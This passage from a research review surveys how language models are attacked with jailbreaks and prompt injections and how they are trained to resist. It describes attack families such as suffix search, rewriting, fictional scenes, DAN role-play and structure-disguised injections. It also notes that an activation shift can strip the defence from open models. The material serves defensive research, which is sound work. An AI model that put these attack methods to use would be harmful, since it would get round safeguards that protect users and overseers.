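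Individual attacks varied widely around the average. The success rate of an attack that searches through random-looking text fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario, while that of the strongest natural-language attack fell only from 100% to 94.6%. Shi and colleagues suggest that natural-language attacks still worked so well partly because Gemini 2.5 is more capable overall. They had found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack.

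Shi and colleagues also ran an easier test, replaying 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They write that without the adaptive tests, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. This is the practical case for using an attacker that learns, because a model that resists earlier attacks may have little protection against an attacker that adapts to it.

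OpenAI measured its figure of under 4% with an attacker that could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6, which is a harder test than Google's replay. But the two companies tested different models on different tasks, so we can't tell from the figures whether a co-trained attacker makes better training data than Google's automated attacks. GPT-Red had also finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. A successor trained against GPT-5.6 might succeed far more often, as the longer-trained version of Shade did against Claude Opus 5.

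## The case for training against the attackers a model will meet

The methods described so far take most of their attacks from automated searches or trained attacker models. Another approach starts from what real attackers do. Its supporters argue that a model's capacity and its developer's training budget are limited, so both should go to attacks that actually occur. Capacity can run out, as it did in the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD.

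In the invented example of casual, skilled and expert attackers, halving Model A's failure rate against casual attackers would prevent 450 failures per 100,000 attempts, while stopping every expert would prevent only 40. If every failure does equal harm, a developer who can make only one of these improvements should reduce failures against casual attackers. In the training formula, this means setting the attacker distribution P to an estimate of the mix of attackers in deployment.

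### Threat models drawn from real attackers

The argument predates chatbots. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed well over fifty papers on defending classifiers. In nearly all of them, the attacker received a random input, usually a picture, and could change it only slightly. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a real system whose attackers needed their changes to be undetectable. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and spammers write their messages from scratch.

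Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to base the attacker's goals, knowledge and options on a real system. They praised an earlier spam filter whose designers had noticed spammers deliberately misspelling telltale words and built it to cope. The filter would still have failed in the worst case, but it dealt with what spammers were doing at the time.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a model defended against a narrow worst case can still fail against other attacks. Mądry and colleagues' digit network resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, but its accuracy fell to zero when Gilmer's team changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked. A person could still read every digit. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model.

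Whether a defence is worth having depends on how common attackers are. Suppose that a defence adds c points of error on ordinary inputs and removes g points of error on attacks. It lowers the total error only if the share of inputs that come from attackers, p, satisfies

p > c / (c + g)

If c is 4 and g is 36, attackers must send more than 10% of inputs for the defended model to do better. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended image classifier beat an undefended one only if attackers sent at least 7.1% of the pictures. That figure assumes a particular ten-step attack, and a stronger attack that reduced the defence's benefit would raise it.

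Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, cautioned that attackers look for errors, so an error that is rare on ordinary inputs can still matter a great deal if it is easy to find and repeat. An estimate of P therefore has to describe what attackers send, which may look very different from ordinary traffic.

### Estimating the mix of attackers

Logged conversations are the most direct evidence, because nobody asked the users to attack. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) gathered 2.2 million of them from six public datasets for *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if automatic ratings marked both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, and 1.6% of conversations qualified. They compared jailbreaks with normal conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as variety of vocabulary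 and how far the text could be compressed. Only three of 36 comparisons showed even a small difference. In the one large dataset with dates spanning a long period, the complexity of users' messages hardly changed. The researchers conclude that there is a practical limit to how complex ordinary users' attacks become, which would make the attacks a model actually meets easier to cover in training than the worst case.

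Toxicity is a poor test for a jailbreak, however. It can miss a polite request for help with a weapon and flag an abusive exchange in which the user never tried to get round a refusal. Complexity isn't the same as attacker strength either, since a short, simple prompt can be very effective. A careful attacker also has good reason to avoid services that publish users' conversations.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) makes more detailed use of logs, turning them into training data with a system called WildTeaming. The researchers took single-message conversations that an automatic filter had flagged as harmful, ran the prompts on a lightly safety-trained model, and kept the roughly 17,000 that drew a harmful answer. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts. GPT-4 then searched the rest and found 105,438 uses of tactics, which fell into 5,688 clusters. This procedure leaves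 out attacks spread over several messages, attacks that the filter missed, and attacks that failed on that one model.

The researchers then had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. The co-training experiments took their disguised test requests from the resulting dataset, WildJailbreak. Its tactics come from real users, but choosing them at random doesn't preserve how often users combine particular tactics.

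Training on this data worked well. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions, with and without parts of WildJailbreak. The table gives attack success rates on plain requests from HarmBench, on the DAN role-play jailbreaks, and on WildJailbreak's own test set.

| Safety data added | Plain requests | DAN | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
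| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% |
| Both | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% |

The training data had to include both kinds of request, as well as harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The model refused 54.4% of these harmless prompts when trained without them, and 1.6% when trained with them. The WildJailbreak column overstates how well the method works because the same process produced the training and test prompts, so the fall on DAN is better evidence.

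Public jailbreak collections show which attacks are easy to find. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) explicitly estimated P using archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The copies record the votes through most of 2023. Piet and colleagues assumed that a novice picks a jailbreak with probability proportional to its net votes, and that an experienced attacker picks one with probability proportional to how fast its votes are rising. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day, with an equal chance of using either rule.

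Votes are biased towards famous techniques, because they measure popularity rather than use and a private technique gets none. The equal split between novices and experienced attackers is a guess. Labels can also be unreliable. When Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 prompts that another collection had labelled as jailbreaks, they found that an attacker could combine only about a third of them with any harmful request.

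A developer who pays red-teamers can choose their targets and have them attack a model before release. But paid workers attack what they are asked to, for as long as they are paid, and they may not try very hard. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which paid workers helped to write, used an average of 1.8 tactics each, compared with 6.3 for the logged prompts. Part of that gap may come from the filter, which kept only logged prompts that had worked on a model. Even so, Anthropic concluded from running its own safety filters that regular human red-teaming is essential, because developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases.

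Open contests attract people who try hard. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The attackers could see the conversation leading up to their injection and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks rather than an estimate of how often attacks happen. A few skilled entrants also had a disproportionate influence on the results.

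The mix of entrants also depends on the contest. Gray Swan, which ran that contest, opened another in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Its chief executive told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, so fewer people can and want to do it.

Organisers remove still more information about frequency when they turn entries into a benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest whose organisers kept at most five, for a total of 4,700 attacks. An attack that a thousand people used may therefore count no more than one that a single person used.

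A developer can correct some of these biases by weighting each kind of attack by its share of real attacks divided by its share of the data. If experts make half of a contest's attempts but 0.1% of real ones, each expert attempt gets a weight of 0.002. But this requires knowing the real shares, and weighting can't add kinds of attack that are missing from the data.

### Distributional adversarial training

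A developer can also generate attacks that resemble natural text. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain why models that resist elaborate automated searches can still fail when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. They split the error of adversarial training into two parts. One is poor coverage, where the training prompts leave out many of the ways people naturally phrase things. The other is poor search, where training misses the most damaging change to a given prompt. They argue that earlier methods worked on search and neglected coverage.

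The quantity they want to reduce is

R = E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is a harmful answer, x is a prompt that leads to it, and δ is a shift in the prompt's embeddings. The average is over natural prompts and harmful answers, in the proportions in which they occur together in language. Better coverage improves the estimate of the average, and better search improves the estimate of the maximum.

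To sample natural prompts, the developer works backwards from a harmful answer. This is awkward for ordinary language models, which write from left to right. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so it can take a fixed answer and fill in a prompt that might have come before it. Distributional adversarial training uses one as follows:

1. Take the opening of a harmful answer for each of 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench.
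2. Have the diffusion model generate 1,000 possible prompts for each answer.
3. Try these prompts on the model to be trained, and keep the 16 per behaviour that a judge scores as most effective.
4. Run the embedding attack from continuous adversarial training on each of the 1,600 remaining prompts.
5. Train the model to refuse, with a penalty for changing its original behaviour on harmless requests.

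Hu and colleagues put no practical limit on the size of the embedding shift. On Llama 3, they limited the attack to 20 steps instead.

### The fidelity bound

The method relies on the diffusion model's prompts being close to natural ones. Hu and colleagues measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let d be an upper limit on this distance between the generated and natural prompts, averaged over harmful answers. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

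|R − R_generated| ≤ 2Md

where R_generated is the same risk calculated with the generated prompts. The proof is short. The averages of any quantity between −M and M under two distributions differ by at most 2M times their total variation distance. Applying this to each harmful answer and averaging over the answers gives the bound. If M is 1 and d is 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. If d is 1, the bound is 2, which is the full range of the loss, so it provides no information.

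The argument depends mainly on the assumption that d is small. Hu and colleagues don't measure d, and doing so would require knowing the true distribution of natural prompts. The bound also applies to everything the diffusion model generates, whereas the developer trains on only the most effective 16 of every 1,000 prompts. That selection moves the training distribution away from the natural one and towards the worst case. "Natural" also refers to language in general, which may differ from what attackers type.

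### Coverage and search together

Hu and colleagues tested each trained model on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B. The natural-prompt attack tries about a thousand prompts from a diffusion model, and the random attack makes a thousand random changes to spelling and capitalisation.

| Training | GCG | Rewriting by a second model | Random changes | Plain request, 1,000 tries | Natural prompts | Any attack |
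|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Natural prompts alone | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

Continuous adversarial training and training on natural prompts alone have the same any-attack success rate, 88%. Continuous adversarial training stops the random changes completely but fails against natural prompts. Training on natural prompts alone greatly reduces failures on those prompts but leaves the model vulnerable to random changes. Combining the two lowers the any-attack rate to 36%, which counts against relying on either realistic attacks or a worst-case search alone. On the larger Qwen2.5 14B, the combination reached 18%, compared with 93% for continuous adversarial training and 75% for MixAT.

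Training on more prompts per behaviour also helped. Raising the number from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of the natural-prompt attack, the strongest in the test, from 54% to 22%. The table lists 32% for the same attack with 16 prompts, perhaps because the model in the table complied with slightly more harmless requests.

The prompts also had to be effective, so even the realistic part of the method depends on choosing strong attacks. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour instead of the 16 most effective, the natural-prompt attack succeeded on 61% of requests rather than 22%. Training on one effective prompt per behaviour worked better than training on 16 ineffective ones.

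The main weakness of this evidence is that the result depends largely on the natural-prompt attack, which comes from the same kind of generator as the training prompts. Without that attack, the any-attack rate implied by the other columns is 4% to 10% for MixAT and 8% to 18% for distributional adversarial training, so MixAT might well come out ahead. Hu and colleagues have some evidence that the natural-prompt attack is a fair test. Prompts it found for Llama 3 also worked on five other models, and did so more often than prompts from GCG or random changes. That suggests the prompts exploit a general weakness rather than a quirk of one model, but a test on logged attacks from real users would be more convincing.

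### Attackers who change

The main objection to this approach is that attackers change their methods once a defence is in place, so past attacks are a misleading guide. Gilmer and colleagues describe the problem in terms of who moves first. If attackers choose their method without regard to the model, their attacks have a fixed distribution, and the developer can collect samples and train on them. If attackers can study the model, the distribution depends on the model's parameters, so training changes the distribution the developer was trying to match.

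Piet and colleagues measured how quickly training data goes out of date. They trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, even though none of the attackers knew about the detector. Piet and colleagues attribute the rise to AI companies training their models on known jailbreaks, which pushed attackers to find others.

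This is consistent with Creo and colleagues' finding that attacks aren't becoming more complex. Attackers can replace one simple trick with another, and a model trained on the old one may fail against the new one.

Recent logs can also underrepresent attacks that no longer work, because people stop sending them. If a developer then removes these attacks from training, they may work again. Cai and colleagues saw a similar effect when their image classifiers lost resistance to weak attacks while training on stronger ones. An estimate of P therefore needs to draw on older attacks as well as current traffic.

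### Retraining on newly seen attacks

Supporters can accept that attackers will change their methods, and try to respond quickly when they do. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from one example of a new attack. They used six kinds of jailbreak and protected three language models with a separate classifier that checks each prompt. For each kind, they gave another model one example and had it try to write 1,000 similar attacks for different harmful requests. They then retrained the classifier on these attacks and on harmless prompts.

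After the classifier was retrained using one example of each kind of attack, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds, and by more than 15 on variants it hadn't been trained on. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Without the generated examples, the average success rate across both tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with them. But Peng and colleagues prepared the variants in advance, so the test doesn't show what happens when attackers study the retrained classifier for weaknesses.

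Piet and colleagues also corrected for the drift in their data by retraining their detector every week on its own judgements of the latest prompts, with no new human labels. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the detector trained only on the first month. Retraining on weekly human labels did no better. This works because the attacks in the data changed gradually. A detector may not recognise a completely new kind of attack and would then mislabel it, so Piet and colleagues recommend a separate monitor for those.

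The best evidence from a live product comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a safety filter from the Chinese security company Sangfor. This filter is also a small separate model. When it misses a new kind of threat, staff confirm the threat and supply at least 30 examples. Automated agents then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, select those most useful for correcting the filter's errors, and retrain it on these and the data kept from earlier rounds.

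Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further human help. Each of the six that Ming and colleagues examined took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the old manual process. They scored the filter with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a filter misses harmful text or blocks harmless text. The original filter scored between 22 and 84 on the six threats, and each retrained version scored between 97 and 99 on the threat that had prompted it. Scores on earlier threats stayed high. From the first version to the last, scores rose on five of six general safety benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the other.

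The system failed twice on the remaining threat, attacks in a language with little training data, and human staff took over. Three of the six threats examined were new harmful topics rather than new disguises, so the results are only partly about jailbreaks. The times also start when staff confirm a threat, so they leave out how long attackers had already been using it. Ming and colleagues keep the human check because an attacker could otherwise corrupt the training data with misleading traffic.

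All three studies retrained a small separate model, which is much quicker than retraining the language model it protects. Piet and colleagues note that the safety training of deployed models is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A developer could therefore train the main model on the best estimate of P and use a filter to handle changes between releases.

AI companies sometimes update the main model in response to a new attack. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a newly adversarially trained model for the agent in its Atlas browser, after its automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injection. Because OpenAI found the attack itself, it could respond without waiting for the attack to appear in its logs. It still expected attackers to keep adapting, and Fortune (2025) quotes its view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

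Rapid retraining always leaves a gap between the first successful attack and the update. Peng and colleagues consider this gap acceptable when each failure does little harm or when an attacker needs many successful exchanges to do serious damage. When a single answer could do great harm, they warn that rapid response alone may not be enough.

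## Does resistance to one kind of attacker carry over to others?

Between the first use of a new attack and the next update, a model's only defence is what it learned from older attacks. That defence depends on carry-over, meaning resistance to attacks that training left out. Developers who use worst-case training hope that a model that resists the strongest attack found will also resist attacks the search missed. Those who use co-training hope that attacks written by a model prepare the defender for attacks written by people. Those who copy the present mix of attackers need future attacks to resemble current ones.

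Poor carry-over is easy to miss in a test. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, explain why for prompt injection. Suppose that someone sorts attacks into classes, and that R(c) is the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacker who uses only class c. If a test covers only the classes in a set S, then

min over c in S of R(c) ≥ min over all c of R(c)

The test is too optimistic unless S contains the class that works best against the model. Letting the attacker adapt doesn't fully solve this. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one technique, which disguises planted text as part of the conversation's structure, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general search evidently didn't use that technique as effectively as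 it could have.

### From weaker attackers to stronger ones

In image classification, resistance to an attack can mostly disappear when the attacker takes more steps. Cai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-161 network on photographs of house numbers, using ten-step PGD attacks that could change each pixel by up to 12 brightness levels. The network classified 88% of pictures correctly under ten-step attacks, but only 9% under fifty steps and 5% under a hundred.

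Step size may be part of the reason. A ten-step attack moves a pixel by a tenth of the limit, or 1.2 levels, at each step and usually leaves it at one of 11 values. A hundred-step attack moves it by 0.12 levels at each step and can also reach values in between. The network may have learned to handle only the coarse changes.

The same method produced a much better network when Cai and colleagues picked the version with the best worst-case accuracy on held-out images. This network kept 40% to 50% accuracy under every PGD attack of three steps or more. It was about half as accurate as the first network under ten-step attacks, but at least eight times as accurate under hundred-step ones. A very high score against the training attack can therefore be a warning sign, and a developer should choose between versions of a model by testing them against stronger attacks than those used in training.

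Results for language models are more encouraging, at least within one family of attacks. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that add a suffix, a string of tokens found by automated search, to the end of a harmful request. Longer suffixes tend to work better, but finding them during training takes more time and memory, so the paper examines how long the training suffixes need to be.

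Their theory uses the same kind of simplified transformer as Fu and Wang's later theory of embedding attacks. Its prompt contains N ordinary examples of a linear regression problem, each with d features, followed by M examples that the attacker may alter. Fu and colleagues proved that the model's error under attack is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered examples in training and in the attack. Only the last term depends on them, and it is proportional to (√M_test / M_train)⁴. It therefore stays the same if M_train grows in proportion to the square root of M_test. If an attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the developer only has to double the length used in training.

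The proof assumes a single-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. It also assumes that the altered part isn't much longer than the rest of the prompt, and that the attacker can move each altered example only a limited distance, proportional to √d. Training is assumed to start from particular small parameter values, continue for unlimited time, and minimise an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself. The result describes how the required length grows but doesn't give a number of tokens, so a developer still needs experiments to choose a length.

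Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG, using suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. Training with 20-token suffixes cut attack success by at least 30% in every experiment, including those with 120-token attacks. Training Vicuna 7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes.

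When GCG was also the test attack, the correlation between the success rate and √M_test / M_train was above 0.7 on all five models. This is good evidence that training on short suffixes protects against long ones, but weak evidence that the square root is the right form. Any success rate that rises with the suffix length in the attack and falls with the suffix length in training would correlate with many such ratios, including M_test / M_train.

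OpenAI's result for GPT-5.6 also supports the idea that resistance carries over from weak attacks to strong ones. After training on GPT-Red's weaker attacks, the model resisted more than half of the stronger ones. In both cases, the same attacker produced the training and test attacks.

### From one family of attacks to another

Fu and colleagues also tested two attacks that don't use suffixes. In one, a second language model rewrites the request, and in the other, the request is set inside a fictional scene. The table gives both attacks' success rates after training with suffixes of different lengths.

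| Attack | Model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Vicuna 7B | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 55% |
| Rewriting | Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 26% |
| Fictional scene | Vicuna 7B | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Fictional scene | Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Resistance from suffix training carries over to other kinds of attack, and it carries over completely to the fictional scene. But training with 50-token suffixes gave no more protection against rewriting than training with 5-token suffixes. Making the suffix attacker stronger in response to rewriting attacks would therefore use more compute for no clear benefit.

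Resistance carried over unevenly even among suffix attacks. On Llama 3, the success rates of two other suffix searches showed no significant correlation with the ratio that had correlated with GCG's success rate. Fu and colleagues suggest, as Mazeika and colleagues did, that developers may need to train against several attacks. Such training can still miss a family of attacks, such as Hu and colleagues' natural prompts, which succeeded against models that resisted elaborate searches (see the previous section).

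Resistance to one kind of change can even conflict with resistance to another, as Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh showed for image classifiers in 2019. Suppose a picture's label depends on one strong clue and many faint ones. An attacker who may change everything slightly can reverse all the faint clues but not the strong one, so a classifier can resist this attacker by relying on the strong clue. That classifier fails against an attacker who may change a few things a lot, because this attacker can reverse the strong clue. A classifier that relies on the faint clues resists the second attacker, who can reverse only a few of them, but fails against the first.

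Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical model, there must be a trade-off between robustness to different kinds of change. They found similar trade-offs on real pictures, where networks trained against several kinds of change were less robust to each kind than networks trained against that kind alone. On handwritten digits, training against three kinds at once gave only about 50% accuracy under attack, partly because of gradient masking.

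It's less clear that language models face this conflict. The correct response to a disguised harmful request is usually the same whatever the disguise, so learning to recognize one disguise needn't make another more effective. MixAT's results fit this explanation, since training on both rewordings and embedding attacks left fewer successful attacks than training on rewordings alone.

Adversarial training can make a language model more vulnerable to an attack it hasn't seen. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on prompt injections from fixed templates and from RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered around two templates. After training, one unseen family of injections succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

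That is a rise of 21 successes in 420 test cases, which could be chance. The average success rate over five test families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But those five families included the two templates that RL-Hammer had converged on, so the drop probably overstates how far the protection extended.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack

If an attacker model keeps repeating itself, collecting more of its attacks may not help. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested this in November 2026. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that they ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They retrained one copy of the model on each attacker's successful injections, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither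 had seen.

| Attacker used for training | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Highest success rate among three unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

Training against PISmith, the attacker that found more attacks, produced the weaker defence. The researchers think this is at least partly because both attackers reuse a few tricks with new wording. By their measure, both attackers' collections of attacks gained little variety after the early part of training, so most of PISmith's additional attacks may have been near-copies.

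The evidence for this is fairly thin. The final test had only 40 tasks, and one model was hijacked on 19 of them and the other on 11. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried, but if each set-up were equally likely to go either way, at least three would show it 31% of the time. The two collections may also differ in more than variety. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that more successful attacks always make better training data.

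The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. The researchers picked them because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The 47.5% and 27.5% rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary task would go wrong.

The researchers' remedy, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique it hasn't found before. RL-Hammer already checked for variety, but it compared only wording, and its developers found that the attacker could pass the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

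He and colleagues, who come from the same three universities, describe a reward of this kind in detail:

1. A language model writes a short description of the strategy behind each attack. The developer converts the descriptions into embeddings.
2. An algorithm finds a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to approximate all of the descriptions.
3. For each new attack, the algorithm selects the basic strategies that best match its description. A judge model scores from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the attack.
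4. The attacker receives a variety reward of 1 − (score − 1)/4, on top of its reward for succeeding.
5. Every 50 training steps, the developer adds the successful attacks that scored 1 or 2 and recalculates the basic strategies.

A familiar attack with a score of 5 gets no variety reward, however it is worded, and an entirely new one gets 1. Once a new strategy enters the set, repeating it earns less. The second step minimises

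½ ‖X − VA‖² + α · |A|

where the columns of X are the descriptions, the columns of V are the basic strategies, and A contains the weights for combining them. The penalty α on the total size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, so each description uses only a few basic strategies.

He and colleagues tested the variety reward by splitting the attacker's training into five phases and training a new defender on the attacks from each. Without the reward, the success rate of an unseen attack rose from 20% against the first defender to 25% against the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The opposite trends are encouraging, but the run with the reward began with a much weaker defender, and the last defenders were only five points apart.

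Jailbreak research cited by Damianakis and Psounis provides better evidence that variety matters. In that research, resistance to unseen attacks improved as the training data covered more techniques, even though the amount of data stayed the same.

A high attack success rate doesn't guarantee a wide variety of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis ran their automated attacker, AutoPI, against the open model Qwen3.6-35B in two ways, allowing 529 attempts per scenario. When AutoPI reworked one strong starting attack, it broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques in their catalogue. Working through the whole catalogue broke 42.9% of scenarios but produced successful attacks with 31 techniques. They didn't train a defender on either set of attacks, so it isn't known which would make better training data.

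The same problem arises when measuring a defence. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of three defences against prompt injection. The defence that lowered the attack success rate most did not remove the most distinct vulnerabilities, and none of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

Carry-over may also depend on what the model learns from each attack. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to check, before each action, whether the action followed from the user's request. The request stays the same however an attacker words the injection, so a model that checks its actions against the request doesn't need to recognise the wording. Adding this reasoning to the supervised training described above reduced the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. The success rate of an adaptive attack fell from 40.0% (16 of 40 hard tasks) to 27.5% (11 of 40).

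PIPETTE also trains the model to check its actions. According to Zorz, ordinary injection attacks succeeded against PIPETTE-trained agents in less than 0.5% of attempts on average, and attackers that could rewrite their injections about 250 times broke at most 10% of the 40 hard tasks. These results are good, but they don't show how much of the resistance came from the varied attacks and how much from the checking.

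### From fixed attacks to adaptive attackers

By October 2025, researchers had used adaptive attackers to defeat most of the published defences they tested, including many that had looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks. Later results from He and colleagues show that a fixed test may reveal little. The table gives average attack success rates on Qwen3-4B. PIGuard is a separate filter, MELON uses a hidden second run of the agent to detect injections, and MetaSecAlign trains the model itself. RETA, He and colleagues' own method, combines varied attacks with the check on each action.

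| Defence | Five kinds of fixed attack | Six adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The four defences performed almost equally against fixed attacks, but against adaptive attackers PIGuard gave no protection and RETA stopped nearly every attack. A developer who saw only the fixed-attack results would have little reason to prefer one defence to another. The two columns use different tasks, 420 ordinary cases for the fixed attacks and 40 hard ones for the adaptive attackers, so it is fair to compare defences only within a column.

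A fixed test can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two ways of training a model to respond to an attacked prompt as it would to a clean one. Both use pairs of prompts. For jailbreaks, each pair is a harmful request in plain and disguised form. For prompt injection, each pair is a task with and without the planted instruction.

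In output training, the model learns to give the attacked prompt the answer that the original model gave to the clean one, including any written reasoning. In activation consistency training, it learns to have the same internal activations for both prompts just before it begins to answer. The two prompts share their last few tokens, typically about six, because these are standard markers that the software adds. The developer minimises

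Σ ‖h(attacked) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ the activation in the original model. The sum runs over every layer and every shared token. A second term applies the same loss to ordinary harmless prompts, so that the model doesn't drift on those.

Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models both ways, using identical prompts. They tested them first on fixed prompt injections, then against an attacker model that they had trained with reinforcement learning against each defended model. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the order of the two defences reversed:

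| Attack on GPT-OSS-20B | Success after output training | Success after activation consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections, one benchmark | 4.4% | 29.6% |
| Adaptive attacker | 57.4% | 37.0% |

The fixed and adaptive tests used different tasks, which might explain part of the change. But results on the other models also show that resistance to fixed attacks may not carry over to adaptive ones. On Google's Gemma 4 E4B, both methods cut the success of fixed injections almost to zero, but neither stayed effective against the adaptive attacker. Activation consistency training was more robust than output training to adaptive injections on every model except Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, where output training did better but the model became worse at ordinary tasks.

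The results for jailbreaks were similar but not identical. The adaptive attacker succeeded almost every time against the undefended models. Activation consistency training cut its success rate to nearly zero on three of the five models, and output training was much less reliable. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, the two methods were about equal, so even an adaptive test for injections doesn't show which defence is better against jailbreaks.

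A further experiment suggests why the two methods differ. Shah and colleagues gave both versions of a model a jailbreak, along with reasoning in which the undefended model had already decided to comply. In their example, the model with output training continued from that reasoning and complied, while the one with activation consistency training refused. Output training covers the whole chain of reasoning, so the resistance it produces may depend on the model reasoning as it did in training. An adaptive attacker can look for prompts that change this reasoning.

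Shah and colleagues also found that activation consistency training mostly shifts the activations in a single direction. Adding this shift to the original model's activations made the model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model's activations made that model comply again. This matters for open models, because anyone with the parameters could undo the defence fairly easily. Someone who can only send prompts has no direct way to do this.

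OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 provide some evidence that resistance to attacks written by a model carries over to attacks written by people. Wallace and colleagues replayed the prompt injections that people had written for a 2025 competition and, after correcting one grading mistake, found that none succeeded. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks to the model, still had a success rate of up to 4% in the same scenarios. The human attackers had been working against older models, so people who could study GPT-5.6 might do better than those fixed attacks suggest.

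### Recognising attacks and recognising tests

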